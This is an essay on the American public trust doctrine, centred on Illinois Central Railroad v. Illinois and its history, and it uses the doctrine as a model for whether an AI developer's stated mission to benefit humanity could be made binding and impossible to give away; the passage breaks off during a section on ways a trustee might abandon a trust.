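# The public trust doctrine as a model of inalienable obligations held for the public

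## What is a public trust, and what question does it raise about AI missions?

The public trust doctrine is a rule of American law under which a government holds certain resources for the public and may not give up control of them for private ends. It applies mainly to navigable waters and the land beneath them, and state courts have developed most of it. The leading case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), in which the US Supreme Court let Illinois take back more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, off Chicago, that its legislature had granted to a railway company.

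Legislatures can ordinarily sell what the state owns, so an obligation that they cannot shed even by statute is unusual. Some AI developers describe their mission as benefiting humanity. Such an obligation is attractive to people who worry that this mission will be dropped, and they have reason to ask whether the law already contains a model for making it last.

### Private trusts and public ones

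Suppose a grandmother wants her house to go to her six-year-old grandson. She transfers it to the boy's aunt, with written instructions to rent it out, spend the rent on his schooling and transfer the house to him when he turns twenty-one. The aunt is now the legal owner and can sign a lease or hire a roofer, but she must manage the house for the boy's benefit, not her own. Lawyers call the aunt the trustee, the boy the beneficiary and the house the trust property. The grandmother, who created the trust, is the settlor.

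If the aunt gives the house to a friend, someone acting for the boy can go to court, and the court will normally make the friend give it back. The aunt also cannot end her obligation by announcing that she no longer feels bound. A release, an act that ends an obligation, normally has to come from the person to whom the obligation is owed, and a six-year-old cannot give one. The aunt may still be able to sell the house, because many trustees have power to sell trust property at a fair price and hold the money on the same terms. A trust limits what the trustee may do with the property, but a complete ban on alienation, the transfer of property to someone else, requires a further rule.

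In a public trust, the state is the trustee and the public is the beneficiary. Ryan (2020), in *A Short History of the Public Trust Doctrine*, defines the doctrine as a set of public rights and responsibilities that oblige the state to manage certain natural resources in trust for the public. When the American colonies became independent, each new state took over the Crown's title to the land under its tidal waters, and the Supreme Court later extended this rule to states that joined the Union afterwards. Under the doctrine, the trust came with the title, so nobody had to set it up. Many state constitutions now contain public trust provisions, but the obligation does not depend on them.

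The change of trustee matters more than the missing document. Unlike the aunt, a legislature can change the law of trusts, so anyone defending a rule that stops it from disposing of a lakebed has to explain why an ordinary statute is not enough to authorize the disposal. The beneficiary changes too. Ryan describes the modern doctrine as protecting resources for present and future generations, and future generations cannot give their consent.

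### From the Roman seashore to the oyster beds of New Jersey

Histories of the doctrine usually begin with a passage on the sea in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century compilation of Roman law. In Young's translation (*The Public Trust Doctrine*, 2021), air, running water and the sea are "communal by natural right", and so are the shores, because they belong with the sea. Under this law, anyone may walk up to the shore if they keep away from villas and buildings, and anyone may fish in rivers and ports or tie a boat to the trees on a riverbank.

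The passage gives people generous rights but names no trustee who holds the shore on their behalf. Young adds that "common to all" meant something close to "open to the first taker". Huffman (2015), in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*, quotes another of Justinian's texts, under which a man who builds an island in the sea owns it at once, because what belongs to no one goes to whoever occupies it. This is nearly the opposite of a rule that keeps a resource in public hands.

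English law supplied a more useful idea. Around 1670 the judge Matthew Hale wrote a treatise on rights in the sea and its shores that distinguished the *jus privatum*, private title to the soil under the water, from the *jus publicum*, the public's rights over it. (He also identified a third right, the *jus regium*, which Huffman likens to the state's modern power to regulate.) The king held the *jus privatum* in the bed of tidal waters and could pass it to a subject, but the *jus publicum* remained in force, so the new owner could not stop ships from crossing.

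The scope of the *jus publicum* was less clear. It certainly included passage by boat. Hale wrote that the common people had a liberty to fish in the sea and its creeks, except where the king or a subject had acquired an exclusive right. American courts inherited both the liberty and the exception, and had to work out what the exception meant when disputes over oysters arose.

The first of these fights led to the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Arnold v. Mundy* (1821). Arnold bought a farm on the Raritan River in 1814, staked off an oyster bed in the water opposite, and planted oysters there every year. An earlier owner of the farm had tried something similar, but his neighbours took oysters from the bed anyway, and when he resisted, the stronger side usually won. In 1818 Arnold obtained a survey of the bed from the proprietors of East Jersey, a body of private landholders whose title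 went back to a grant from Charles II to his brother, the Duke of York. Mundy and others then took oysters from the bed to test Arnold's claim, and Arnold sued for trespass.

He lost. Chief Justice Kirkpatrick reasoned that tidal rivers, and the land beneath them, were common to all the people. The king had held them for the use of his subjects and could not turn them into private property, so the proprietors had never owned the riverbed and could not have sold it. At the Revolution the king's rights passed to the people of New Jersey, acting through their legislature. Kirkpatrick said the legislature could dam rivers, reclaim the shore, and even let private persons improve oyster beds in return for "reasonable tolls, rents, profits or exclusive enjoyments". But it could not make "a direct and absolute grant, divesting all the citizens of their common right".

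That last sentence states the core of the later doctrine seventy-one years early. The court didn't need it to decide the case, because Arnold claimed under the proprietors and the case involved no grant from the New Jersey legislature.

Despite the ruling in Arnold's case, the legislature passed a law in 1824 that let the state grant exclusive rights in oyster beds for payment. A dispute over a hundred acres under Raritan Bay brought that law before the US Supreme Court in *Martin v. Waddell* (1842). Both men claimed an exclusive right to the bed, Waddell from the proprietors, as Arnold had, and Martin from the state under the 1824 law.

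The Court ruled against Waddell. In Justia's text of the opinion, Chief Justice Taney wrote that the king had held navigable waters and the land under them "as a public trust", and that they had passed to the Duke of York with the powers of government, for the benefit of the colony. When the proprietors surrendered those powers to the Crown in 1702, the waters went back too. Taney declined to rule on whether an English king could still grant an exclusive fishery, though he thought the English courts had settled the point against the Crown. He added that a grant made by the people of an American state had to be judged by different principles, which he did not specify.

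Justice Thompson pointed out in dissent that if Kirkpatrick was right that these waters could never go to private use, then the law of 1824 was void and Martin's claim was no better than Waddell's. Huffman makes the same objection and takes the Court to have upheld Martin's exclusive right. That reads a little too much into the judgment, because the Court relied on the proprietors' lack of title and never examined whether the state could replace them with a grantee of its own. But it is hard to treat the case as authority against private grants when the winning party held one and the majority did not object to it.

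New Jersey's own court settled its position in *Gough v. Bell* (1850). Chief Justice Green rejected Kirkpatrick's view as incompatible with a long series of statutes authorising dams, bridges, piers, docks and private oyster beds. But he conceded, in a passage that Huffman quotes, that a grant of all the state's waters, destroying navigation and fishing entirely, would be "an insufferable grievance".

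### How old is the rule against giving it away?

Historians of the doctrine disagree about how to interpret this record. Kearney and Merrill's *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine* (2004) finds that the law before 1892 mostly gave the public an easement, a right to use property that someone else may own. In an Illinois case of 1842, for example, the owner of land on the bank of the Mississippi also owned the riverbed out to the middle, and could cut the timber on an island there so long as he did not get in the way of navigation. Nobody thought that private ownership of the bed had to be ruled out to protect public passage. Kearney and Merrill argue that the 1892 decision introduced the rule that the state could not transfer the bed at all, and that this rule had no clear precedent in English or Roman law. They acknowledge that *Arnold* anticipated it, but note that the New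 Jersey courts had in effect repudiated *Arnold* by then. They read the "trust" in *Martin* as primarily a public right of access to fish.

Defenders of the doctrine give it a longer history. Ryan traces its principles from Justinian through Magna Carta to the New Jersey cases, and describes how the common law gradually came to treat some resources as too important for anyone in particular to own. Others make stronger claims. Huffman quotes a brief by the law professor Michael Blumm, joined by fifty-three law professors, that calls the doctrine "an inherent limit on sovereignty" older than the US Constitution. Young cites an article by Carolyn Kelly whose title refers to an "unbroken line of precedent" from Justinian to a recent climate lawsuit.

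Huffman calls this version the "heroic" history and prefers one he calls "humdrum". In the humdrum version, the chapters of Magna Carta that defenders cite dealt with fish traps and the king's fishing trips, and mainly protected landowners. The Crown's presumptive title to the shore, which looks like guardianship for the public, began as a way to seize land from holders who had lost their paperwork, and the Crown sold what it seized.

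The dispute affects what judges may do with the limit. If it is older than the Constitution, every American legislature has always been subject to it, and a judge who enforces it is only applying existing law. If judges created it in 1892 to deal with one bad grant, its reach is a matter of policy, and other judges may reasonably narrow it. Huffman openly opposes expanding the doctrine, so he has reason to prefer the second answer.

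On the narrow point about title, though, the sceptics have the stronger case. Kings and legislatures gave away so much shoreline, with so little objection from the courts, that inalienability cannot have been the settled rule. Hale's idea that a public right can survive a transfer, so that the buyer takes the land with the obligation still attached, does look old. Green's concession also suggests that even a court hostile to Kirkpatrick would have objected to a large enough giveaway. Anyone who borrows from this history for another purpose can therefore draw on two different protections, one that bars transfer of the asset and one that allows it but binds the new owner to the same duty.

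The rule's age also doesn't determine whether it is a good one. Kearney and Merrill say their findings show that the doctrine needs better arguments than the usual story of its origins, not that it is a bad idea.

### A fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a Charter in 2018 explaining how it would pursue its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people. In the section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI writes, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

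A fiduciary is someone who must put another's interests ahead of their own in some matter. A trustee is the standard example, so the sentence suggests a comparison with the aunt and the house. OpenAI, which wrote the terms itself, would be the trustee, and humanity would be the beneficiary. The trust property is harder to identify. The nearest candidate in the Charter is "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment", which is a power that OpenAI might come to have and has no definite boundaries.

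OpenAI has also continued to publish and revise statements of its mission and principles. The Charter remained in place after the company's restructuring in October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a comparison by a group that had campaigned against the original plan. But Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed the language about safety from its mission statement when it restructured. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission, does not mention a fiduciary duty, and promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. That promise is valuable, but it assumes that the company may change those principles.

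The sentence in the Charter may not bind anyone. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism for years and then orders a steak, whose friends may think less of him but cannot sue. Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can constrain a company, and notes that enforcement would fall mainly to state attorneys general, since humanity at large could not sue. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* treats the duty as legally binding, with the public as its beneficiaries, but bases it on the founding documents of OpenAI's nonprofit, which have a legal standing that the Charter may lack.

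If there is an obligation here, someone might try to give it away, most obviously the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this nonprofit appoints the directors of the operating company and can replace them at any time. Its board might vote to abandon the mission, or hand control to people who do not share it. A regulator might agree to a deal that drops the mission, or a court might approve new terms. The boy in the house example can speak for himself once he grows up, but humanity will never reach an age at which it can sign a release, and none of these bodies is humanity.

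Whether such an act would work is a legal question, to be answered from cases, statutes and corporate documents. Whether anyone is entitled to release a developer from a promise made to people who cannot be consulted is a moral question, and its answer may differ from the legal one. A board might have full legal power to rewrite its mission and still wrong the people it had promised to serve, and a court might strike down a transfer that would have harmed nobody. Both questions need to be examined. A lakebed case may be precedent for the legal question, but it is only an analogy for the moral one, and the analogy is only as strong as the reasons behind the rule.

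## What did the Supreme Court decide in Illinois Central?

In December 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three that Illinois could take back the bed of Chicago's lakefront harbour from the Illinois Central Railroad. The legislature had granted the land in 1869 and repealed the grant in 1873. The railroad argued that it already owned the land, so the repeal came too late. Justice Stephen Field wrote for the majority that no legislature has the power to give a private company lasting control of a whole harbour.

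### A railway in the lake

In the 1850s Chicago's harbour was the Chicago River, a narrow stream with docks along its banks. Illinois chartered the Illinois Central in 1851 and required it to get a city's consent before laying track there. Chicago consented in June 1852 with an ordinance that routed the railway along the edge of Lake Michigan. The company could use a strip 300 feet wide, and in exchange it had to build a breakwater to protect the lakefront from waves and maintain it for ever.

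The tracks ran on piles driven into the water, in places some 300 feet from the shore. North of Randolph Street, the company bought lots along the lake, filled in the shallows in front of them, and put its depot and piers on the new ground. Owning those lots made it a riparian owner, meaning an owner of land that touches the water. Field later explained that a riparian owner could build wharves and piers out to where the water became deep enough for ships.

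By the late 1860s the river was badly congested, and Chicago wanted an outer harbour in the lake. It was unclear who had the right to build one. Kearney and Merrill describe four rivals for the lakebed (the railroad, the city, the state and the federal government), each with a plausible legal theory. In 1867 private investors had tried to get the legislature to grant them the lakefront. In January 1869 a Chicago legislator named Knickerbocker introduced a bill to give the city the lakebed for three miles out, which the city would hold in trust and could never sell.

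The railroad's president, John Douglas, secretly had a substitute drafted. It followed the city's bill closely, except that it gave the outer harbour to the Illinois Central. The House passed it in February by 52 votes to 30, and the Senate followed in March by 14 to 11. Governor John Palmer vetoed it. He accepted that the state owned the lakebed and could dispose of it, but he complained that the bill did not oblige the company to build anything and sold neighbouring parkland for less than a third of its market value. Both houses overrode him, and the Lake Front Act became law on April 16, 1869.

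### The grant and the repeal

The third section of the Act granted the company the lakebed "in fee", the lawyers' term for full ownership. The grant ran for a mile east of the company's tracks and breakwater, and covered more than a thousand acres. It came with conditions:

- The company had to keep the fee in perpetuity and could not sell it, although it could lease the land to others.
- Everything the land earned counted towards the company's gross receipts, and its charter already required it to pay the state at least 7 percent of those.
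- Nothing in the Act authorised the company to obstruct the harbour or impair the public right of navigation.
- The legislature could still regulate the fees that ships paid to use the wharves and docks.

The company paid no purchase price for the lakebed. Kearney and Merrill point out that the $800,000 mentioned in the Act was for the parkland, where the Illinois Central and two other railways wanted a depot, though later writers have taken it for the price of the harbour.

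The plan met resistance from both the city and the federal government. Chicago's comptroller accepted the first $200,000 for the parkland on condition that the city gave up none of its rights, and the city council then refused to recognise even this conditional acceptance. A federal judge blocked construction of the depot in August 1869. In 1871 the federal government sued over the company's works in the lake, and the settlement of January 1872 barred the company from building beyond a set line without federal consent. Kearney and Merrill think this reduced the grant, in practice, to a margin around what the railroad had already built. Even so, the company reportedly spent about $230,000 on the outer harbour between 1869 and 1873.

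A senator from the Chicago area proposed repealing the Lake Front Act in 1871. The Senate's judiciary committee replied that the company had acquired rights under the Act and that it would be wrong to take them away, and most senators agreed. Opinion had shifted by 1873. Crop prices had fallen, and farmers across the Midwest blamed the railways for what they charged to carry grain. On April 15 of that year, the legislature repealed the Act in a single sentence.

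### Why the railroad expected to win

The company continued to act as if it still owned the harbour, and finished two more piers in 1880 and 1881. On March 1, 1883, the attorney general of Illinois sued, asking the court to confirm the state's title to the lakebed and order the removal of any unlawful works. The company had the case moved from state to federal court.

The railroad's main argument was a good one. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts, and in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court had applied this clause to a state's own land grants. Georgia's legislature had sold an enormous tract in a deal notorious for bribery, and the next legislature had cancelled the sale. The Court decided that a completed grant is a contract, which a state cannot undo by repealing the law that made the grant.

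*Fletcher* protected later buyers who had taken no part in the bribery, whereas the Illinois Central was the original grantee, so the precedent did not settle every accusation against the company. But the Supreme Court still applied its central rule, and in 1873, the year of the repeal, used it to stop Texas from rescinding a grant of public land to a railway. The Illinois Central had also taken care to present itself as a party to a contract. In July 1870 its directors voted to accept the Act, which did not require acceptance, and informed the state that work had begun. Kearney and Merrill suspect that the directors were preparing for a lawsuit.

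Illinois therefore needed to explain why a lakebed was different from the land in Georgia or Texas. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who decided the case in the lower court, ruled for the state without answering that question. He read the Act as a licence to improve the harbour on the state's behalf, which Illinois could withdraw when it changed its policy. The company had paid nothing for these extra powers, did not have to use them by any particular date, and would owe its percentage only when the land began to earn money. Repeal only returned the company to its position under its original charter.

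If the Supreme Court had gone no further than Harlan's reading of the Act as a permit, the case would have set no new limit on what a state can give away. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which grants the land "in fee" to the company, "its successors and assigns". It would be odd to write a permit in those terms, which are normally used in deeds.

### Field's argument

Field agreed that if the Act was only a licence, the state could cancel it. But for most of his analysis he assumed that the company's lawyers were right and the Act was an outright conveyance, so he had to decide whether the legislature had the power to make one.

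Field began with the state's title. Under English common law the Crown owned the land beneath tidal waters, but the Great Lakes have no appreciable tide. Field argued that the tide had only been a convenient test for navigability. Nearly every navigable water in England is tidal, so judges there used the two words interchangeably, but the rule's purpose was to keep navigable waters free from private interference. That purpose applied as much to a lake used by merchant ships as to an estuary. Illinois had therefore owned its part of the bed of Lake Michigan since it became a state in 1818, and held it "subject to the same trusts and limitations" as a seaboard state.

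Those trusts made the title "different in character" from the title to land that a government intends to sell. Illinois held the lakebed for its people, so that they could sail, trade and fish on the waters above it without obstruction by private parties. Field concluded that the state could perform this trust only by keeping control of the property, and so could not give up the trust by transferring the property.

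Field allowed two exceptions. A state may grant parcels of the bed for wharves, docks and piers, because these help the public to use the water. It may also grant parcels whose loss does not substantially impair the public's interest in what is left. A New Jersey opinion he quoted gives the example of shoals and mudflats that obstructed ships and were more useful to commerce once filled in. The exceptions also let Field reconcile his ruling with the many earlier decisions in which judges had upheld grants of submerged land and described the state's ownership as absolute. He said those cases concerned parcels. None had approved a transfer of all the land under a harbour, which he called an "abdication" of the state's general control.

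Field did not think the conditions in the Act left Illinois with that control. The ban on selling the fee was "of little consequence" when the company could lease the land for any period and renew the lease whenever it liked. The clauses protecting navigation only forbade things the company had no right to do anyway. Within those limits, the company could build docks wherever they suited its business, or delay improving the harbour indefinitely. Field also stressed the size of the grant, which was three times as large as the existing outer harbour and as large as the area of all the merchandise docks along the Thames in London. He wrote that everyone would reject a transfer of the harbour to a foreign country, and that every objection to that applied to a transfer to a private company.

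Field then wrote that a state can no more abdicate the trust than it can abdicate its police powers, which are its powers to keep the peace and to protect health and safety. A state may lend those powers to a city for a time, but it can always take them back. Later courts have often repeated Field's comparison.

The last step in Field's argument drew on a dispute about an Ohio county seat. In 1846 the Ohio legislature promised that the town of Canfield would be the permanent seat of its county if the townspeople met certain conditions. They did, but in 1874 the legislature moved the seat elsewhere. The Supreme Court refused to intervene because every legislature has the same power as the one before it, and no contract can remove its control over governmental matters. Field reasoned that this applied even more strongly to a great harbour, whose needs change from year to year, and wrote that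 the "legislature could not give away nor sell the discretion of its successors".

The lakebed's status as trust property and the equality of successive legislatures are separate reasons for the result, and Field never said whether either would have been enough alone. He did admit that he could cite no case in which a court had held a grant of this kind invalid. He explained that, as far as he knew, no great city's harbour had ever passed into a private company's control, which is a fair answer because a court cannot strike down a transfer that nobody has tried to make. His quotation from *Arnold v. Mundy* on "direct and absolute" grants gave him weaker support, because New Jersey's own courts had by then abandoned that position, though Kearney and Merrill think he may not have known this.

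The railroad lost less than the case's fame suggests. It kept its right of way along the lakefront and the tracks on it, and it could keep the piers it had built in front of its own lots unless the lower court found that they extended past the point of navigability. The city won title to the filled land beneath the tracks along its central lakefront, and the state won the lakebed.

### Void, or only revocable?

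Field was inconsistent about whether the grant was void or merely revocable. He wrote that a court would treat a grant of all the land under a state's navigable waters, "if not absolutely void on its face, as subject to revocation". Later he called any such grant "necessarily revocable". In stating the holding, he described the transfer as "inoperative", which suggests it was void, but said in the same sentence that the repeal of 1873 had "annulled" it. He finished by declaring the repeal effective "for the purpose of restoring to the state" the ownership it had before 1869, although Illinois would have owned the lakebed all along if the grant was void.

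Whether the grant was void or revocable matters in practice. If it was void, the Illinois Central never owned the lakebed, and a court could have said so in 1870, while the legislature still supported the deal, provided someone had the right to sue. If it was revocable, the company owned the lakebed until the legislature revoked the grant, and would have remained the owner if the legislature had never done so.

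The Court did not have to choose, because the legislature had repealed the grant nineteen years earlier and the state itself was asking for the land. The majority upheld one legislature's repeal of a grant made by an earlier one. It did not strike down a grant that the legislature of the time wanted to keep.

The opinion fits "revocable" better than "void". Field first asked whether the legislature was "competent" to give up the harbour, which suggests the grant was void, but he immediately restated the issue as whether the company could hold the land "against any future exercise of power" by the state. His arguments from the police powers and from the equality of legislatures also show only that a later legislature must be free to act. On this reading, the case helps a successor who wants the property back, but it does not help an outsider while those in charge accept the transfer. If an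 AI developer's board gave away the developer's mission and no later board regretted it, this part of the opinion would not prevent the loss.

Field remarked that a company might have spent money on improvements under such a grant "which the state ought to pay", but left the point there with "be that as it may". He did not order any payment, and Kearney and Merrill note that nobody had asked for one, because the lawsuit was about who held title. Still, the remark suggests that the state could take back the lakebed without paying for it but reimburse the cost of useful works. The legal scholar James Rasband, whose article they discuss, connects the remark to an old rule for people who build on land they wrongly believe is theirs. That rule protected only those who had acted in good faith, so Rasband infers that Field did not think the railroad had obtained its grant corruptly. One aside is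 thin evidence for that inference, but the remark does fit awkwardly with the word "void", since a state would seldom owe money to a company that had no right to be there.

### Shiras's dissent

Two of the nine justices took no part. Chief Justice Melville Fuller had been a lawyer in the case in the lower court, and Justice Samuel Blatchford owned shares in the Illinois Central. Justices Horace Gray and Henry Brown joined a dissent by Justice George Shiras. Lucius Lamar, David Brewer and Harlan must have been the three who voted with Field, since they are the only others on the list of justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports, Volume 146*. The railroad would have won if one member of the majority had voted the other way. Harlan was reviewing his own decision, and the majority he joined reached the same result by different reasoning.

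Shiras thought it settled that a state owns the land under its navigable waters as completely as any other public land, and may sell it. As recently as 1888, the Supreme Court had written that New Jersey could grant such land to a neighbouring owner or to a stranger, "as the state may see fit". Shiras also argued from the state's own pleadings that Illinois itself assumed the land could be sold. Illinois had complained that the railroad's claim was preventing "an advantageous sale" of the lakebed, and had asked the Court to confirm its right to dispose of the harbour rights "at its pleasure".

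Shiras then attacked the exceptions for parcels. The majority conceded that a state can grant some of the bed to private owners, and he found it hard to see how the validity of that power could depend on the size of the piece. He argued that how much to grant, and how the grant will affect the remaining waters, are questions of judgment that a state's constitution gives to its legislature. Even if size did matter, he did not find this grant unreasonable, because it was small compared with the rest of the lake and a large railway needs a lot of room at its terminus.

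Shiras also did not accept that Illinois had given up control. In his view, the railroad held the land subject to the same sovereign powers as any other owner. It had to respect navigation, and the state could regulate its charges. If it tried to sell the land, the state could get an injunction or have the grant forfeited. Shiras said he did not dispute what the majority had written about the public's rights in the water, but he did not see its relevance, because the railroad had not violated those rights and they could be invoked if it ever did.

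Shiras argued that if Illinois regretted the bargain, it could lawfully condemn the land, meaning take it for public use and pay the owner its value. He denied that the state could keep a power to cancel the contract whenever it became inconvenient. He quoted an early decision in which the Court had denied that a legislature can revoke its own grants at will, and called the repeal of 1873 "an arbitrary act of revocation".

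The complaint about parcels is a good one, but it does not quite answer Field's point, which was about whether the state still controlled the harbour after the grant. Acreage was only evidence of that. This is also why Field, who compared the thousand acres with the harbour, thought they were a lot, while Shiras, who compared them with the lake, did not. A real weakness in Field's reasoning is that control is a matter of degree, and he gave later judges no test for it beyond the words "substantial impairment".

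The dissent's argument about regulation is stronger than its reputation suggests. The state could still forbid obstruction, cap prices and condemn the land, so it had not lost all control of the harbour. But regulation is a poor way to make a reluctant owner build, and the Act had set no deadline. Condemnation would have solved that problem, but Chicago had gained nearly a million people since 1869, and the state would have had to pay the value of a large city's harbour to recover land it had granted for a share of future receipts. Much of the disagreement is over whether the loss from a legislature's bad bargain should fall on the public that elected the legislature, as Shiras's position implied, or on the company that took the deal, as Field's did.

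### What the archives show

For more than a century, lawyers have told the story of the Lake Front Act as a warning about a corrupt or foolish legislature that gave a priceless harbour to a railway and got nothing for the public. Joseph Sax, the law professor whose 1970 article turned the public trust doctrine into a tool for environmental lawsuits, wrote that the public benefits of the grant were "not easy to identify". Almost everyone who repeated the story took the facts from Field's opinion. Kearney and Merrill examined the company's letters, the legislative journals and the Chicago newspapers, and found that the history was more complicated.

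They conclude that the railroad acted mainly out of fear. Its tracks and depot stood on filled land to which its title was uncertain, and rivals kept asking the legislature for the water just beyond them. William Osborn, the company's chairman, explained the grant to investors in London in June 1869: "What we were determined to prevent was the taking possession by anyone else". He added that the existing depot grounds would be enough for ten or fifteen years. But Osborn was writing to shareholders who had been reading hostile press cuttings, so he had good reason to sound modest. In April, when the news was fresh, he had told them that the harbour would be "very remunerative" and that the grant was probably the company's most important step since its founding. That summer, Douglas told him that the company could not give up "one foot" of it. The letters support a defensive motive, but they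 also show that both men knew the grant was valuable.

The charge of monopoly is weaker. The grant began at the south side of the river's mouth, so the docks along the river, which had many competing owners, would have stayed open to everyone. Kearney and Merrill compare the planned harbour to a private toll road beside a crowded public highway. Field knew that the river was the city's original harbour, but he wrote as if the grant covered the whole harbour.

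There was also a respectable public case for the Act. In 1869 everyone assumed that private money would have to build the outer harbour, because the state government had neither the funds nor the engineers. Under the city's bill, Chicago's aldermen would have chosen the builders and collected the rents. Under the railroad's bill, 7 percent of the receipts would go to the state treasury and help people all over Illinois. One supporter told the House that Illinois should not stand still because a certain lakeside resident wanted "to catch a breeze from Lake Michigan". The final House vote split by region, with members from Chicago's own county opposing the Act 5 to 2 and members from outside the Chicago region supporting it 47 to 23.

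The idea that the state lacked the power to sell appeared late, and came from people with a reason to want it. Kearney and Merrill found it in the Chicago papers in March 1869, after both houses had passed the bill. A sceptical reader wrote to the *Chicago Republican* that the city had just been asking the state for the same grant. The reader added that several prominent Chicagoans, including Melville Fuller, the future Chief Justice, had signed a contract to build a private harbour if the state would let them.

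Bribery is harder to judge. One senator said he had heard that "vast sums of money" had reached the lobby. In February 1869 both houses voted unanimously for an investigation, but it is unclear whether a committee ever met. In April, when the House took up the veto override, Knickerbocker told members that the railroad had paid the law partner of a Mr Bailey, the committee chairman who had steered the bill through. Bailey replied that he had taken nothing himself, which left open whether his partner had been paid.

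Some evidence suggests that the company did not buy the legislature's votes. Bailey had forced it to accept an amendment it did not much want, and he later voted to uphold the governor's veto. Lawyers would have been the easiest members to bribe, because the company could have disguised the payments as legal fees, but Kearney and Merrill found no real difference between lawyers' support for the bill and that of other members. Outside the Chicago region, the bill did worse among House members whose districts the Illinois Central served, where the company had the most contacts, which would be strange if it was buying votes. Those members split almost evenly, while members from districts it did not serve backed the bill by 32 to 9.

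The company's own letters are more damaging. In January 1869 Douglas wrote to Osborn that he was "accepting success at almost any reasonable expense if we can't do better". In February he wrote that it was important "above all to confine within our own knowledge the steps taken to secure it". Ordinary lobbying would not have needed that much secrecy. The company's chief lobbyist, Alonzo Mack, later sued at least one of the railways for his fees, but he died before the trial, and the Chicago fire of 1871 would have destroyed his complaint. Kearney and Merrill say the record from 1869 does not prove corruption but "probably leans in that direction", though they doubt corruption was the main reason the bill passed.

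Many members seem to have had honest grounds for their votes, which weakens Illinois Central as a warning about captured legislatures. It weakens the rule itself less, because Field did not rest his decision on the "much criticism" he said the passage of the Act had attracted. By his reasoning, an honest legislature that sold the whole harbour for a good price would have had no more power to bind its successors than this one did.

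## What exactly can the trustee not give away, and why?

In law, saying that the Illinois legislature "could not" give away the harbour is a stronger claim than saying it "was not allowed to". The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld explained the difference in 1913. He complained that lawyers tried to describe every legal relation, including trusts, with only "right" and "duty". He proposed eight terms instead, which Pomona College sets out in a table of opposites and correlatives.

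### A duty and a disability

A duty is something a person must do or must not do. A power is the ability to change a legal relation, such as an owner's ability to transfer ownership by signing a deed. A person who lacks a power has a disability. If someone who lacks the power to transfer ownership signs the deed anyway, ownership does not change.

Suppose a farmer promises her neighbour never to sell her own field to a developer, then sells it to one who knows nothing about the promise. She has broken a duty and the neighbour can sue her, but the developer owns the field. If she instead signs a deed giving the developer her neighbour's field, the developer gets nothing, because she had no power to transfer it. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a disability and the neighbour has an immunity, meaning she cannot change the neighbour's rights.

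The aunt who holds a house in trust for her nephew is more like the farmer selling her own field. She has the power to sell the house, though she must use that power for the boy's benefit. Even if she breaches that duty by selling, a buyer who pays a fair price and has no reason to suspect a trust will normally keep the house, and the boy will be left with a claim against his aunt. A friend who received the house as a gift would not have this protection.

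Field's rule has no such protection for innocent buyers. His argument did not depend on what the railroad had paid or what it knew about the trust. In his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, he wrote that a conveyance "in disregard of a public trust" can contain "no irrepealable contract". He also wrote that the trustee must hold and manage the property, so the state has a duty as well. But if the state had only a duty, the railroad would have kept the harbour, and the people of Illinois would have had only a grievance against their legislature.

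Hohfeld's terms also clarify Field's uncertainty about whether the grant was void or revocable. If it was void, the legislature had no power to transfer the lakebed at all. If it was revocable, the legislature could transfer the lakebed but could not give the railroad an immunity against a later repeal. The railroad would then have owned the land subject to what Hohfeld called a liability, meaning that someone else could end its ownership. The legislature had a disability either way, but a much smaller one if the grant was revocable.

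### Inalienability, full and limited

A later classification asks how the law protects an entitlement once someone has it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished three kinds of protection:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone can take the entitlement without the holder's agreement by paying a value that a court or other public body sets.
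- Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

The same thing can have all three kinds of protection. An ordinary buyer must persuade a homeowner to sell, the government can take the house for public use if it pays compensation, and a sale the owner makes while drunk may be invalid.

The justices in *Illinois Central* disagreed about which of these rules to apply and who held the entitlement. Shiras, who dissented, thought the railroad owned the lakebed and Illinois could take it back by paying its value, which is a liability rule. Field thought the public held the entitlement and the legislature could not sell it. Kearney and Merrill use Calabresi and Melamed's vocabulary to explain that Field's innovation was to turn a public easement into an inalienability rule.

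If the grant was only revocable, though, "inalienable" is too strong a word. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, describe a middle position in which the holder may transfer an entitlement but keeps a right to cancel the transfer, and cannot give up that right. Under American copyright law, for example, an author who has sold a copyright can take it back during a five-year window that opens after thirty-five years, even if the contract says otherwise. Field's phrase "necessarily revocable" describes a similar right with no waiting period or deadline.

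In Porat and Sugarman's basic version, the seller who cancels returns the payment and owes nothing more. They also allow a variant in which the seller pays limited compensation, which would fit Field's aside that the state perhaps ought to pay for improvements. But few companies would build a pier on land that the state could reclaim the next year, so a right to revoke at any time may discourage investment almost as much as a ban on the sale.

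### Five ways to let go of a trust

A trustee's "giving up" a trust could mean any of five acts. They have different effects, and Field's opinion treats them differently.

| Act | Example at the harbour | Can the state do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the asset | A deed to the whole lakebed | No, except for parcels that help the public use the water or whose loss does no substantial harm |
| Delegating its management | Putting a city in charge of the docks | Yes, if the state can take the powers back |
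| Changing the means | Moving the docks or filling in shallows | Yes |
| Changing the purpose | Closing the port to make a bird reserve | The opinion does not settle this |
| Releasing the obligation | A statute declaring that the state owns the lakebed free of any trust | Apparently not |

Field distinguished selling from delegating by whether the state could take back decisions such as where to put the docks, which an owner or a manager may make. He allowed a state to lend its police powers to a city, and he described without criticism Chicago's own bill of 1869, which would have given the city the lakebed with "all the necessary powers for its wise management". A state can normally change a city's powers by statute, but it could not have replaced the railroad's directors.

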